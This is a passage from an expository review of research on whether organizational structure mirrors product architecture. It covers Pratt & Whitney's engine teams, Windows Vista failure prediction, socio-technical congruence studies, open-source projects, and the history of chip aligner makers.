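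This might have been because an integrative component affects its neighbours in several ways at once, so their designers have to stay in touch. The team responsible for the intermediate case, a part of the low-pressure compressor, needed detailed information about the oil system and regularly talked to the externals and controls group. Two modular systems may have only one or two important dependencies between them, which are easier to overlook. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13) in the fullest model, which also allowed for components that affect each other through a third.

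### The cost of missing conversations

Two of the programme's major setbacks began when teams did not deal with strong interfaces between their modular systems. In one case, excessive loads damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, but nobody noticed until the first engines entered service. The second problem cost much more to fix because it affected engines already in production as well as those in development.

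Missing a weak interface typically reduced performance or durability only slightly. However, an engine may stay in use for 25 to 30 years, so Sosa and colleagues warn that small losses can add up to large warranty and service costs.

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a Component Requirements Document, which broke the engine's requirements down to the level of systems. Teams had to keep it up to date, which was meant to encourage them to talk with other groups. But a written specification can replace a conversation only for the dependencies its writers know about. In two cases, teams followed the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. If they had met, they would have discovered that loads passed between their components in ways the document did not mention, and these loads later caused problems.

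Other teams did notice what the document left out. A low-pressure turbine team realized that one of the tests planned for the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, so it arranged to meet a fan team. Teams working on different modular systems had 25 conversations where the experts had listed no interface. Many of these concerned real dependencies, some of them critical. Engineers who had worked on previous engines were using their experience to look for problems before the tests. The company learned from this and formed dedicated teams for its next engine, including one for the burner's effects on components downstream and another for the loads that spread through an engine when it loses a fan blade.

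These cases show that a missing conversation can be expensive, but not how often it is. The researchers did not trace what happened at each of the 176 cross-border interfaces without a conversation, or count the problems at interfaces the teams had discussed. They also report that the programme set new industry standards for development speed and cost. An organization can evidently do well with no direct conversations about two-fifths of its known interfaces, so the share left undiscussed is a weaker guide to performance than knowing which interfaces they are.

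### Physical dependencies

The software comparison in the previous section counted function calls, which exist because a programmer wrote them. Many dependencies in an engine exist whether or not anyone intended them, because heat, load and moving air pass between parts, including parts whose designers have never met.

The two studies therefore test different claims. Two groups of programmers who never talk may never write a call between their modules, so the organization can affect which dependencies exist. In an engine, loads pass between components whether or not the teams talk, but teams that don't talk may fail to design for them. The engine study mainly tests whether teams noticed dependencies created by the physics, which is closer to Thompson's view that people arrange themselves around the work. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association, though they believe that interfaces mostly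 led to conversations, not the reverse.

The contrast between physical and software dependencies has limits. Engineers choose many physical dependencies, for example when they decide which part will carry a load. Software also has unplanned dependencies, as when two programs need the same memory.

The interface matrix lists the dependencies that experts knew about, and what they knew may have depended on how the company divided the engine. If engineers understood their own system best, they would have listed its internal interfaces more completely than its interfaces with other systems, making the systems look more independent than they are.

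The unexpected conversations give a rough idea of how large this error might be. If the 53 between systems all concerned real interfaces that the experts had missed, the share of possible interfaces between systems that exist would rise from 13% to 15%, still far below the 70% within systems. This check would miss dependencies that were neither listed nor discussed, but there would have to be well over a thousand of them to remove the difference. The boundaries between the engine's systems therefore probably followed real clusters of dependencies, and not just the divisions between design groups.

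Pratt & Whitney had arranged its groups to match the engine's systems, so the study cannot separate the effects of physics and the company's earlier decisions on where the borders between those systems fell. Separating them would require a comparison with a similar engine from a manufacturer whose teams were arranged differently.

All 2,862 pairs come from one project in one company, so the study covers only a single organization. Sosa and colleagues do not claim that their results are general, though they expect similar ones wherever firms organize teams by component, as car and aerospace companies often do. A single case can show that a successful company with teams arranged around its product can still miss critical dependencies, but not how common that is or whether another arrangement would have missed fewer.

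### Knowing more than the firm makes

The company assigned each part of the engine to specialists and employed separate integration teams to understand how the parts worked together. The six integration teams made up a tenth of all the teams but took part in 257 of the 680 conversations in the survey, or 38%. They dealt with almost every component team.

*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) examines the development of aircraft engine control systems, which regulate fuel flow and other settings. It describes engine makers as firms that "know more than they make", because they bought components from suppliers but kept the knowledge needed to integrate them.

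*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001) criticizes the common assumption that a firm's decision to make or buy a part also determines what the firm needs to know about it. A firm can stop manufacturing a part and still employ engineers who understand how it works, in which case its knowledge extends beyond the work it does itself.

This is partial mirroring, in which an organization's knowledge extends beyond the tasks it performs. Suppose an engine maker designs the turbine and a supplier designs the control unit. The division of tasks mirrors the modules, with one firm for each, but the division of knowledge might not, because the engine maker may understand both components while the supplier understands only the control unit.

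If Parnas's information hiding were applied strictly, the engine maker would not need its extra knowledge. It would need to know only how to connect the control unit, and the supplier could change anything inside the unit. This works as long as the agreed interface covers every way the unit affects the engine.

Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons why that condition fails in products that combine many technologies. The technologies develop at uneven rates, and their effects on one another in the finished product are hard to predict.

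The electronics in a control unit can change several times during the life of one turbine design. A supplier might offer a new unit that adjusts the fuel flow much faster than the old one, but has the same plugs, fits in the same space and meets every written requirement. A faster increase in fuel changes how quickly the turbine heats up and may disturb the airflow in the compressor. The supplier and the people who make the turbine blades may know little about each other's fields. Unless somebody understands both, the problem may first appear in a test or in service.

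An engine maker with its own control engineers can recognize that the new unit is more than a replacement part. It can ask the supplier to limit how fast the fuel flow changes, have the turbine team check the temperatures, or rewrite the interface to include the rate of change. It can also learn from its suppliers' progress without manufacturing everything itself. Brusoni and colleagues describe the result as a loosely coupled network, in which the suppliers specialize and the engine maker keeps the ability to integrate their work.

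Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) argue on similar grounds that a modular design does not automatically coordinate the firms that make it. Systems integrators still have to manage those firms, and to do so they need to know about more technologies than they use in-house. Standard interfaces may therefore let firms work separately most of the time, but someone must notice when the interfaces no longer match the product.

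Patents offer some wider evidence. In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used them to trace the fields of knowledge behind airframes and aircraft instruments, and concluded that systems integrators must have the broadest knowledge of any firms in the industry. Patents are an imperfect record of what a firm knows, because it may keep some inventions secret and its engineers may understand technologies they did not invent.

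Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) describe aircraft engine technology as increasingly complex and interdependent, and conjecture that the firms coordinating its international supply chains therefore need even broader technological knowledge.

The evidence for partial mirroring comes largely from detailed studies of particular firms and industries. These studies can show how the arrangement works, because a researcher can follow a component from supplier to engine and ask who spotted a problem. They provide weaker evidence that the extra knowledge caused a firm's success. Engine makers may also keep this knowledge to bargain with suppliers, or because they once made the parts themselves.

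The choice of firms is a further difficulty. Colfer and Baldwin found that partial mirroring was common among successful firms, but they point out that management researchers often choose successful firms to study. Firms that paid for broad knowledge and failed anyway would seldom appear in this literature. A more convincing test would compare integrators that bought the same components but kept different amounts of expertise.

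### Ties from an earlier design

Knowledge and contacts from an earlier product can also mislead an organization. According to Colfer and Baldwin, *Patterns of modularization* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2011) showed that firms in the aircraft industry relied on organizational ties they had developed under a previous technical architecture, which led to design flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

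Colfer and Baldwin treat the case as an example of the mirroring trap, in which an organization fitted to its current design fails to see or adopt a new one. Suppose that component A depended on B in the old design, and their makers learned to consult each other. In the new design, A depends on C instead. The makers of A and B may keep meeting because they know each other and the meetings used to be useful, while nobody arranges a meeting between the makers of A and C. The organization would then still mirror the old design.

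Old ties can help teams as well as hinder them. At Pratt & Whitney, experience with previous engines helped some teams find dependencies that the experts had not listed. The PW4098 kept much of the earlier engine's design, so engineers' knowledge of loads and temperatures was still largely relevant. Such knowledge is riskier to rely on when more of the dependencies have changed, especially if the new parts look so familiar that nobody checks.

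Two groundings are too few to show how much inherited ties raise the risk of failure. Other programmes may have relied on old contacts without serious trouble, and newly formed organizations also produce flawed designs. Investigators can still test the explanation against any one failure. The flaw should involve a new or changed dependency between people who had not been consulting each other about it. If they had discussed it regularly, the old pattern of ties would not explain the flaw well.

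## Software faults in Windows Vista and in open-source projects

Researchers can test whether missing conversations do harm on many more cases in software than in a single engine programme. Programmers store their changes in a version control system, which records who changed which file and when, and users later discover which parts fail.

### Who wrote each part of Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used such records to study Microsoft's operating system Windows Vista. Several thousand engineers worked on its more than 50 million lines of code, which were compiled into 3,404 binaries, files of machine code that each combine many source files. The researchers matched each binary's editing history with Microsoft's staff records, which show who reports to whom, and calculated eight measures of how the company had divided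 the work.

The paper illustrates the measures with an imaginary company of 100 people in three organizations, where 32 engineers made 250 edits to one binary. The binary's owner is the lowest-level manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. Here, that is the manager of a seven-person group that made 190 of the edits.

| Measure | Value in the example | Expected sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
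| Engineers who edited the binary and are still at the company | 32 | More |
| Engineers who edited it and have since left | 0 | More |
| Edits | 250 | More |
| Owner's level in the hierarchy | Two levels below the heads of the three organizations | Higher up |
| Owner's group as a share of its organization | 7 of 30 people (23%) | Larger |
| Share of edits from the owner's organization | 200 of 250 (80%) | Smaller |
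| Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 (16%) | Smaller |
| Organizations that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | More |

Most of these rest on reasoning close to Conway's. A larger group has more pairs of people to coordinate, and engineers in different organizations are more likely to misunderstand each other's goals. In Vista, an average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that had already shipped in an earlier version of Windows, which makes 465 possible pairs. Only two of the 31 had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista.

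### Predicting failures from the organization

Nagappan and colleagues counted each binary's failures in the six months after Vista's release and classed the binary as failure-prone if the count reached a statistical cut-off. They used logistic regression, which combines several measures into an estimated probability, to predict which binaries were failure-prone. They split the binaries at random 50 times, each time fitting the model to two-thirds of them and testing it on the rest.

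To test whether the organization predicted failures better than the code did, the researchers built five other models from more familiar measures. Code churn is how much code programmers add, change or delete, and how often. Test coverage is the share of the code that tests exercise. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

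| Model | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 failure-prone binaries | False alarms, per 100 failure-prone binaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% | 16 | 13 |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% | 20 | 22 |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 34 | 17 |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% | 30 | 24 |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | 46 | 11 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 37 | 22 |

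The organizational model had the highest precision and recall. Its lead over the churn model is harder to interpret because both models include the number of edits, which describes the history of the code at least as much as the organization. A binary that a single engineer rewrote every week would have a high number of edits. Nagappan and colleagues found that all eight measures helped to explain failures, but they did not report how well the other seven would have predicted failures without the number of edits. They also did not combine organizational and code measures in one model to test how much the organizational measures add.

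The paper doesn't report what share of the binaries were failure-prone, so readers can compare the 86.2% with the other models' figures but not with random guessing.

The measures can also predict failures well without identifying their cause. Difficult code probably attracts more edits from more groups. If three organizations sent engineers to repair a binary that kept crashing, the measures would correctly predict further failures even though the organizations hadn't caused them. All the measures describe Vista as it stood at release, so they can't show whether a binary's problems began before or after many people worked on it.

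The study's main limitation as evidence on mirroring is that it never compares the architecture with the organization. The eight measures describe how many people and groups worked on a single binary, but not whether that binary depends on others or whether the engineers on either side of a dependency talked. A binary written by one small team would score well even if it depended on 20 others written by teams its engineers had never met. Measures like these would probably not have predicted Pratt & Whitney's two major setbacks, which began at interfaces between components with separate teams.

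The Vista result does support a narrower warning about dispersed ownership. When several organizations edit the same component, it is more likely to fail, whatever the reason.

### Distance and the number of people

Dispersed ownership could do harm because the engineers work in different places, because they have different managers, or simply because there are many of them. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) tested the first possibility by comparing post-release failures in Vista components whose engineers were spread over several locations with failures in components whose engineers worked together. They found that location made little difference, contrary to the conventional wisdom that distributed development is riskier.

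In Vista, at least, working in separate locations was a weak indicator that engineers had failed to coordinate, which weakens the case for counting a shared location as an organizational tie. But Microsoft is a single employer, so the result may not apply when engineers in different locations also work for different firms.

Distance can still slow work down. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus found that distributed tasks took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks at one site. In *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, Herbsleb (2017) reviewed research at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies and attributed such delays only indirectly to distance. Tasks that involved several sites also involved more people than comparable tasks at one site, and the number of people strongly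 predicted delay.

So the number of people may matter more than where they sit, but a headcount does not show which of them needed to talk or whether they did.

### Calculating who needs to talk

Socio-technical congruence is the degree to which people whose work is interdependent communicate with each other. Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and their collaborators developed a way to calculate it in papers from 2006 and 2008. *Decaying Socio-Technical Congruence as a Method to Account for Architectural Changes* (Wagstrom, Herbsleb and Carley, 2009) describes the measure as relating a team's coordination to the needs created by the assignment of tasks and the dependencies between them.

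The needs come from multiplying three tables:

*Coordination needs = A × D × Aᵀ*

The matrix *A* shows who works on which task, the matrix *D* shows which tasks depend on which others, and *Aᵀ* is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. In software, a task can be work on a particular file.

Suppose Alice edits file 1, Bob edits files 2 and 3, Carol edits file 3 and Dan edits file 4.

| Assignments (*A*) | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
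| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dan** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

File 2 depends on file 1, and file 4 depends on file 3. In this example each file also counts as dependent on itself, so two people who edit the same file count as needing to coordinate.

| Dependencies (*D*) | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
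| **File 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **File 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **File 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **File 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying *A* by *D* gives the files that matter to each person. Bob's row becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, because he edits files 2 and 3 and file 2 depends on file 1. Dan's becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Multiplying the result by *Aᵀ* replaces those files with the people who edit them.

| Needs (*A × D × Aᵀ*) | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
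| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dan** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal doesn't matter here because it pairs each person with themselves. Any other number above zero means that the two people need to coordinate, which gives four pairs: Alice and Bob, Bob and Carol, Bob and Dan, and Carol and Dan. Bob and Dan share no file, but Dan's file depends on one that Bob edits.

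Now suppose Alice talks to Bob, Bob talks to Carol, and Alice talks to Dan. Two of the four needs have a matching conversation, so congruence is 50%. Alice's conversations with Dan don't affect the result, because the measure excludes ties where no dependency exists.

If Dan also starts talking to Carol, congruence rises to 75%. A manager could instead take file 3 away from Bob and leave it to Carol. Bob would then no longer need to coordinate with Carol or Dan. Two coordination needs would remain, one of them met, so congruence would still be 50%, even though the number of unmet needs would have fallen from two to one. A project can therefore reduce its coordination problems without raising its congruence.

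The answer also depends on how researchers identify dependencies. They can look for references in the code, such as the function calls in MacCormack and colleagues' comparison, or for files that programmers tend to change together. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) reports that files changed together had been the more reliable guide to who needed to coordinate, presumably because they reveal semantic relationships that function calls don't show. Coordination needs also keep changing as people's assignments and the dependencies change. Wagstrom and colleagues found that in a large open-source community the measure explained more when they gave older links slightly less weight.

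### Congruence at two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb used data from two companies, one of which they and their collaborators had studied in the earlier papers. Both companies tracked work as modification requests, each for a repair, an improvement or a new feature.

| | Data storage product | Automotive system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 114 | 380 |
| Teams | 8 | 37 |
| Sites | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
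| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
| Code | About 5 million lines | About 7 million lines |
| Resolved modification requests | 8,257 | 4,170 |

The storage company was young and its product was new, while the automotive company had well-established processes and a mature product. Developers at the storage company could coordinate through a shared team or a shared site. The researchers also had records of the developers' comments on modification requests and their chat messages.

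*An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, a review of research on Conway's law by Betz, Moss and colleagues, reports that developers at the storage company completed modification requests in 32% less time when their coordination matched their needs. Working at the same site and communicating both helped.

The later study added the automotive company and examined failures as well as speed. At both companies, higher congruence was associated with better productivity, and larger gaps between needed and actual coordination were associated with more software failures. This is direct evidence, from two quite different settings, that a mismatch does harm.

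It still does not prove that more communication would have helped. Managers do not assign people to teams at random, and a manager who groups interdependent work sensibly may also run the project better in other ways. Counting teammates as coordinated also mixes two kinds of benefit. A team may finish sooner because its members talk, or because it has all the files it needs and does not have to wait for another team.

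The automotive company assigned each of the system's 562 components to a single team. This made responsibility clear and looks like a model case of mirroring, but 2,340 of the 4,170 modification requests (56%) still involved more than one team.

### Successful and failed builds

A build turns the current source code into a working version of the program, and it fails if the pieces don't fit together. Programmers run continuous builds often to check recent changes, and integration builds to check that larger parts of the system work together. Builds are therefore an early test of whether developers have coordinated.

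Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011) used them to study a project with 151 developers at seven locations over 12 months. According to Betz and colleagues, continuous builds were more likely to succeed when congruence was higher, but integration builds were less likely to. If coordination simply prevented mistakes, it should have helped most in integration builds, where the work of different groups came together.

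People may have talked more because an integration build was already having problems. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the correlation between communication and build failures could make useful communication look harmful.

In *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development*, Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar (2012) report another result from the same study, that congruence had little relation to success for most builds. Kwan and his co-authors thought this was because developers on such a distributed project could coordinate in ways other than talking to each other directly.

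### Patterns in 25 open-source projects

*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of the question, found no benefit from congruence. It examined 25 open-source projects, including the database Cassandra and the data-processing program Spark. The projects had about 25 to 1,350 developers and histories of three to more than ten years.

The researchers looked for small patterns in the links between developers and files, rather than calculating one percentage for each team. In a triangle, two developers edit the same file and communicate with each other. In a square, they edit two files that depend on each other and also communicate. Each pattern has an "anti-motif", in which the file links are the same but the two developers have no recorded communication. In the four-person example, Bob and Carol form a triangle. Carol and Dan form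 a square anti-motif, because Dan's file depends on Carol's and they do not talk.

The researchers divided each project's history into three-month periods and counted the patterns in each. They took communication from mailing lists and public issue trackers, where people report and discuss bugs. They tried three definitions of a dependency between files: references in the code, changes made at the same time, and similar vocabulary in comments and names.

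Such patterns can arise by chance, since a developer who edits dozens of files and writes hundreds of messages will form many triangles. Mauerer and colleagues therefore rewired each network at random, keeping the number of links that each developer and file had, and counted the patterns again. The real counts differed from the random ones in nearly every period, so communication was related in some way to the structure of the work. But the counts of silent pairs were just as far from random, so the test does not show that developers usually talked where their work overlapped.

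The researchers then asked whether files with more communication had fewer bugs for their size, or less churn. They treated high churn as a sign of poor quality, which is debatable because programmers also change a file often when adding useful features. Their models allowed for the length of each file, the number of developers who had edited it and several measures of its complexity.

Congruence explained very little. In models that put all the factors on a common scale, it rarely accounted for more than 10% of the total influence and often for less than 5%. More communication was associated with fewer bugs in one period and more in another, without any visible trend. The results were similar for all three kinds of dependency.

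Because the benefits of a conversation might take time to appear, the researchers also compared communication in one period with quality in the next. They then tested the reverse, in case bugs led to more discussion later. Neither comparison showed a meaningful relation.

The length of a file and the number of developers who had worked on it did consistently correlate with its bug density. The link with the number of developers fits the Vista study, where the number of engineers was one of the warning signs, and Herbsleb's findings on delay. None of this research proves that extra people cause the trouble, because buggy code may bring in extra people. Still, the number of people predicted problems more consistently across these studies than whether the right people had communicated.

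Mauerer and colleagues conclude that managers should not spend much time optimizing communication to reduce bugs or churn, and would do better to work on things such as automated testing. They also suggest that it hardly matters whether Conway's law is true. This goes beyond their evidence, because they tested whether a match between people and code improves two measures of quality, whereas Conway claimed that the organization shapes the design. A design can have boundaries in the wrong places without having more bugs per line. It may instead take more work to extend, or lack a feature that would have required two groups to cooperate.

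### The size of the effect in the companies

Mauerer and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with Cataldo's because Cataldo's effects were small. They point out that in one of Cataldo's models of completion time, the coefficient for a form of congruence was −0.05, compared with −0.4 for a request's priority and 0.31 for the size of the change. A request's priority is also much easier to change than who works with whom, which takes a reorganization.

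This comparison is weaker than it looks because the size of a coefficient depends on the units of the variable. The coefficients −0.05 and −0.4 are comparable only if one step in congruence means about as much as one step in priority. Mauerer and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that congruence doubles, but congruence is a share, so values above 50% cannot double. If the estimate is right, a 32% reduction in completion time would be well worth having.

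They also misstate the size of the earlier research, giving 154 developers in two projects when the two companies in the 2013 paper had 494 in total. Their own sample is still about ten times as large, with roughly 5,300 contributors, counting each person once for every project they worked on.

The two sets of studies also disagree less than they seem to, since much of Cataldo's evidence concerns speed, which Mauerer and colleagues did not measure. Two developers who talk to each other may save days of waiting and still write as many bugs. The studies do conflict over faults, where Cataldo and Herbsleb found a relation and Mauerer and colleagues did not.

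### Explaining the conflict over faults

*Conway's Law Revisited*, a paper on the evidence for mirroring, calls the benefits of aligning people and product "less clear" for software than for physical products. Betz and colleagues noticed that the results depended on how each study measured congruence. Of the 76 papers they analysed, only 15 reported evidence for or against Conway's law. More of the evidence supported the law than opposed it, but the amount and direction of the evidence varied with the definitions.

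One possible explanation is that companies and open-source projects work differently. Employees may have to change unfamiliar code because a manager assigns it, while volunteers can stick to parts they already understand. Open-source communities must also be able to absorb contributions from strangers. If they have organized their work to need little conversation, more conversation will bring little benefit. Mauerer and colleagues consider this a minor concern because companies have adopted many open-source tools and methods. But volunteers and employees can use the same tools and still have different reasons for choosing their work, so the explanation remains plausible.

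The projects' architecture may have had a similar effect. All of them had average coupling between their parts, and Mauerer and colleagues suggest that communication might matter more in a tightly coupled system.

Another possibility is that the records are missing some conversations. Contributors who work for the same employer can talk in the office, and others may meet at conferences or write privately. Mauerer and colleagues think developers are unlikely to use such channels extensively without leaving a public trace. They also obtained similar results with and without the issue trackers, but this check cannot detect conversations that appear in neither the trackers nor the mailing lists. They did not account for what people said or how often, so a single reply on a mailing list counted as much as a year of close collaboration.

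Their figures for HBase, another database, suggest that their data were incomplete or that the method exaggerated the need to talk. They scored each file from −2, if every pair of developers with interdependent work had communicated, to +2, if none had. The average score for HBase was 1.6, which corresponds to nine pairs that had not communicated for every pair that had. The median was 2, so the researchers found no matching communication in at least half of the cases. At Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, teams discussed 61% of the interfaces that experts had identified.

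Most of the database project's coordination needs were probably not serious, since the project succeeded despite ignoring nine-tenths of them for a decade. Two people who edit the same long file within three months may work on unrelated functions and have nothing to discuss. If a few important dependencies are mixed with many trivial ones, even a strong benefit from discussing the important ones could disappear in the average. This dilution seems the best single explanation for the result Mauerer and colleagues found, and they accept that any real effect must lie at a higher level than pairs of files. It can't be the full explanation, though, because Cataldo's group also started from files.

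Developers may also have coordinated through the code itself. A programmer can read a colleague's latest change, run the tests and adjust her own work without sending a message. The researchers would then record that the two had not communicated, even though they had coordinated successfully. This agrees with the explanation Kwan and his co-authors gave for their builds.

Difficulty could also hide a benefit of discussion. Hard problems produce both bugs and discussion, so the most discussed files may have no fewer bugs than the rest, even if discussion prevents some. Comparing different periods does not fully solve this, because a bug, the discussion about it and the repair can all happen within a few weeks, and so within the same three-month period.

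It is also possible that congruence has no meaningful effect on faults, and that the two companies' results came from good management or careful grouping of work. The open-source study is strong evidence against the simple rule that a project will have fewer bugs if more of the people who edit related files write to each other, but it is much weaker evidence that failing to discuss an important interface does no harm.

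Researchers could separate these possibilities by starting from the faults. For a sample of serious failures, they would find out which dependency was involved, whether the people on both sides knew about it, and whether they had discussed it in any form. They would also need the same information about similar dependencies that caused no trouble, to estimate how much more often undiscussed dependencies fail than discussed ones.

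## Chip-printing machines and car modules

Two groups can discuss a dependency only if someone in one of them suspects it exists. In two industries, the way firms had divided the work made important dependencies hard to notice. Makers of chip-printing machines stayed organized around an old design after the dependencies had changed. Carmakers handed whole sections of the car to suppliers before anyone understood how those sections affected the rest of it.

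### Five generations of aligners

A photolithographic aligner prints circuit patterns on the silicon wafers that become computer chips. The chipmaker coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and the aligner shines light onto it through a mask that carries the pattern. A chip may need as many as twenty layers, so the machine has to place each pattern precisely over the ones below.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, traced the history of the firms that made these machines. They collected the research costs and sales revenue of every product development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer of each project where possible. They then asked the people who knew each firm to correct their account of it.

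The basic components stayed the same over those years: a source of visible light, a device to focus the image, a system for lining up mask and wafer, and a mechanism to hold them in place. How these components worked together changed four times. The table gives each firm's share of all sales of that type of machine up to 1986.

| Generation | How it prints | Largest seller | Sellers from earlier generations |
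| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | The mask sits just above the wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
| Second stepper | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

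A different firm sold the most machines in each generation. Established firms nearly always invested heavily in the next generation but gained little from doing so.

The succession was less orderly than it appears in the table. Perkin-Elmer introduced its scanner in 1974 and soon became the largest firm in the industry, but proximity aligners came into wide use only in the late 1970s, with Canon's machine. The scanner is therefore a poor example of a newcomer displacing an established leader. The shares for the second stepper are also provisional, because the data end just after it came onto the market.

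### Kasper's proximity aligner

Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. In five years its engineers had cut the smallest feature the machines could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. But contact between the mask and the wafer could damage one or contaminate the other, so that year Kasper brought out the first aligner that could also print with a small gap between them.

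Contact and proximity aligners both have a mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it separates them only during alignment. They then touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel, so small errors in the mechanism hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to keep the mask parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right height throughout the exposure. How well it does this depends as much on how it is joined to the other components as on its own design, so engineers could no longer treat it as nearly independent of the rest of the machine.

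Kasper treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its range and changed the gap-setting mechanism only slightly. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 on could print with a gap, but customers rarely used them that way. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed distortions from processing, because these had been the main problem with its contact aligners.

A team at Kasper also examined Canon's rival machine and called it "merely a copy" of their own. It did contain the same components and perform the same functions. But the team judged it by criteria Kasper had developed for contact aligners, so Canon's redesigned gap mechanism seemed unimportant to them. Kasper's sales declined until the company left the industry in 1981.

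Henderson and Clark attribute only some of Kasper's difficulties to the gap mechanism. Kasper also struggled to design an accurate automatic alignment system and to manage high-volume manufacturing, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s.

### How an old design stays in an organization

Henderson and Clark explain such failures by distinguishing component knowledge, which is about how each part works, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts fit together and affect each other. An architectural innovation changes the links between components but not the basic idea behind each one, so it makes only architectural knowledge obsolete.

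Their example is a firm that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade would be an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning would be a radical one that needs new components and expertise. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and a control, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, so the motor's size and the weight of the housing affect the other parts in new ways. The ceiling-fan maker would recognize every component and might well conclude that it already understood the product.

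Once an industry settles on one main design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. Henderson and Clark describe three places where the old answers remain:

- Communication channels form between people whose components affect each other. If the motor and blade designers meet every week, their meeting reflects what the firm has learned about motors and blades.
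- Information filters let people ignore what has not mattered before. The designers of the control may learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what the motor is made of.
- Problem-solving strategies record where to look first. A firm may learn that the best way to make a quieter fan is to work on the link between the motor and the housing.

All three save time as long as the design is stable, but they are hard to correct because nobody has to think about them. In the 1970s, for example, a carmaker's body engineers designed an engine hood in a new, thinner steel. They used their usual methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, although nobody quite knew why. In tests, the hood resonated with the engine's vibrations.

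When the design changes, these habits keep the organization in the mirroring trap, because the people who could discover the new dependencies have no reason to meet or to take an interest in each other's information.

Kasper illustrates a misleading filter well, but it is weaker evidence about borders between teams because Henderson and Clark do not describe how it had grouped its engineers. GCA is closer to Conway's idea, since it grouped its engineers by component and the communication channels between departments followed the structure of its first stepper. Nikon's stepper differed mainly in how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, and few engineers at GCA were responsible for understanding that. Like Kasper, GCA first called its rival's machine a copy. Even after it recognized the threat, it could improve individual components but not build a second-generation stepper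 that performed well enough for the market.

The borders between GCA's departments may well have been functional when the firm drew them, since they suited a machine that outsold all its competitors. The borders stayed the same when the dependencies between the machine's parts changed, and from then on they reflected the firm's history rather than the machine's physics.

The study is limited as a test of the mirroring hypothesis. Henderson and Clark say they assumed that an organization's knowledge comes to mirror its product, so their cases illustrate the idea but do not test it. They chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation. Most of the people they interviewed were also explaining old decisions after the market had shown who was right, which makes an overlooked mechanism seem more obvious than it was.

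Another explanation is that the newcomers had better technology. Canon and Nikon made cameras, and their experience with lenses may have helped. But optics can't easily explain Kasper's failure, because the important difference there was mechanical. A stronger test would compare established firms that organized their engineers differently and then faced the same new machine. Canon had experience with an earlier generation and still made 21% of scanner sales, so it would be useful to know whether its engineers were organized differently from Kasper's.

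### Modules from the assembly line

Car modules began as a way to organize assembly, according to MacDuffie's *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame* (2013). From the 1970s, carmakers moved some bulky assemblies off the main line to separate lines in the same plant, where workers could build and test them without leaning into a car body. In the 1980s, American carmakers began buying seats, one of these assemblies, from suppliers, whose plants often had no union and paid less. Instrument panels and front ends followed in the early 1990s.

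People in the industry started to call these assemblies modules only then. They meant a large group of neighbouring parts that a supplier assembles and a carmaker installs in one step. MacDuffie uses a stricter definition from the design scholar Karl Ulrich, in which each component of a modular product performs one function and has interfaces that make it easy to separate.

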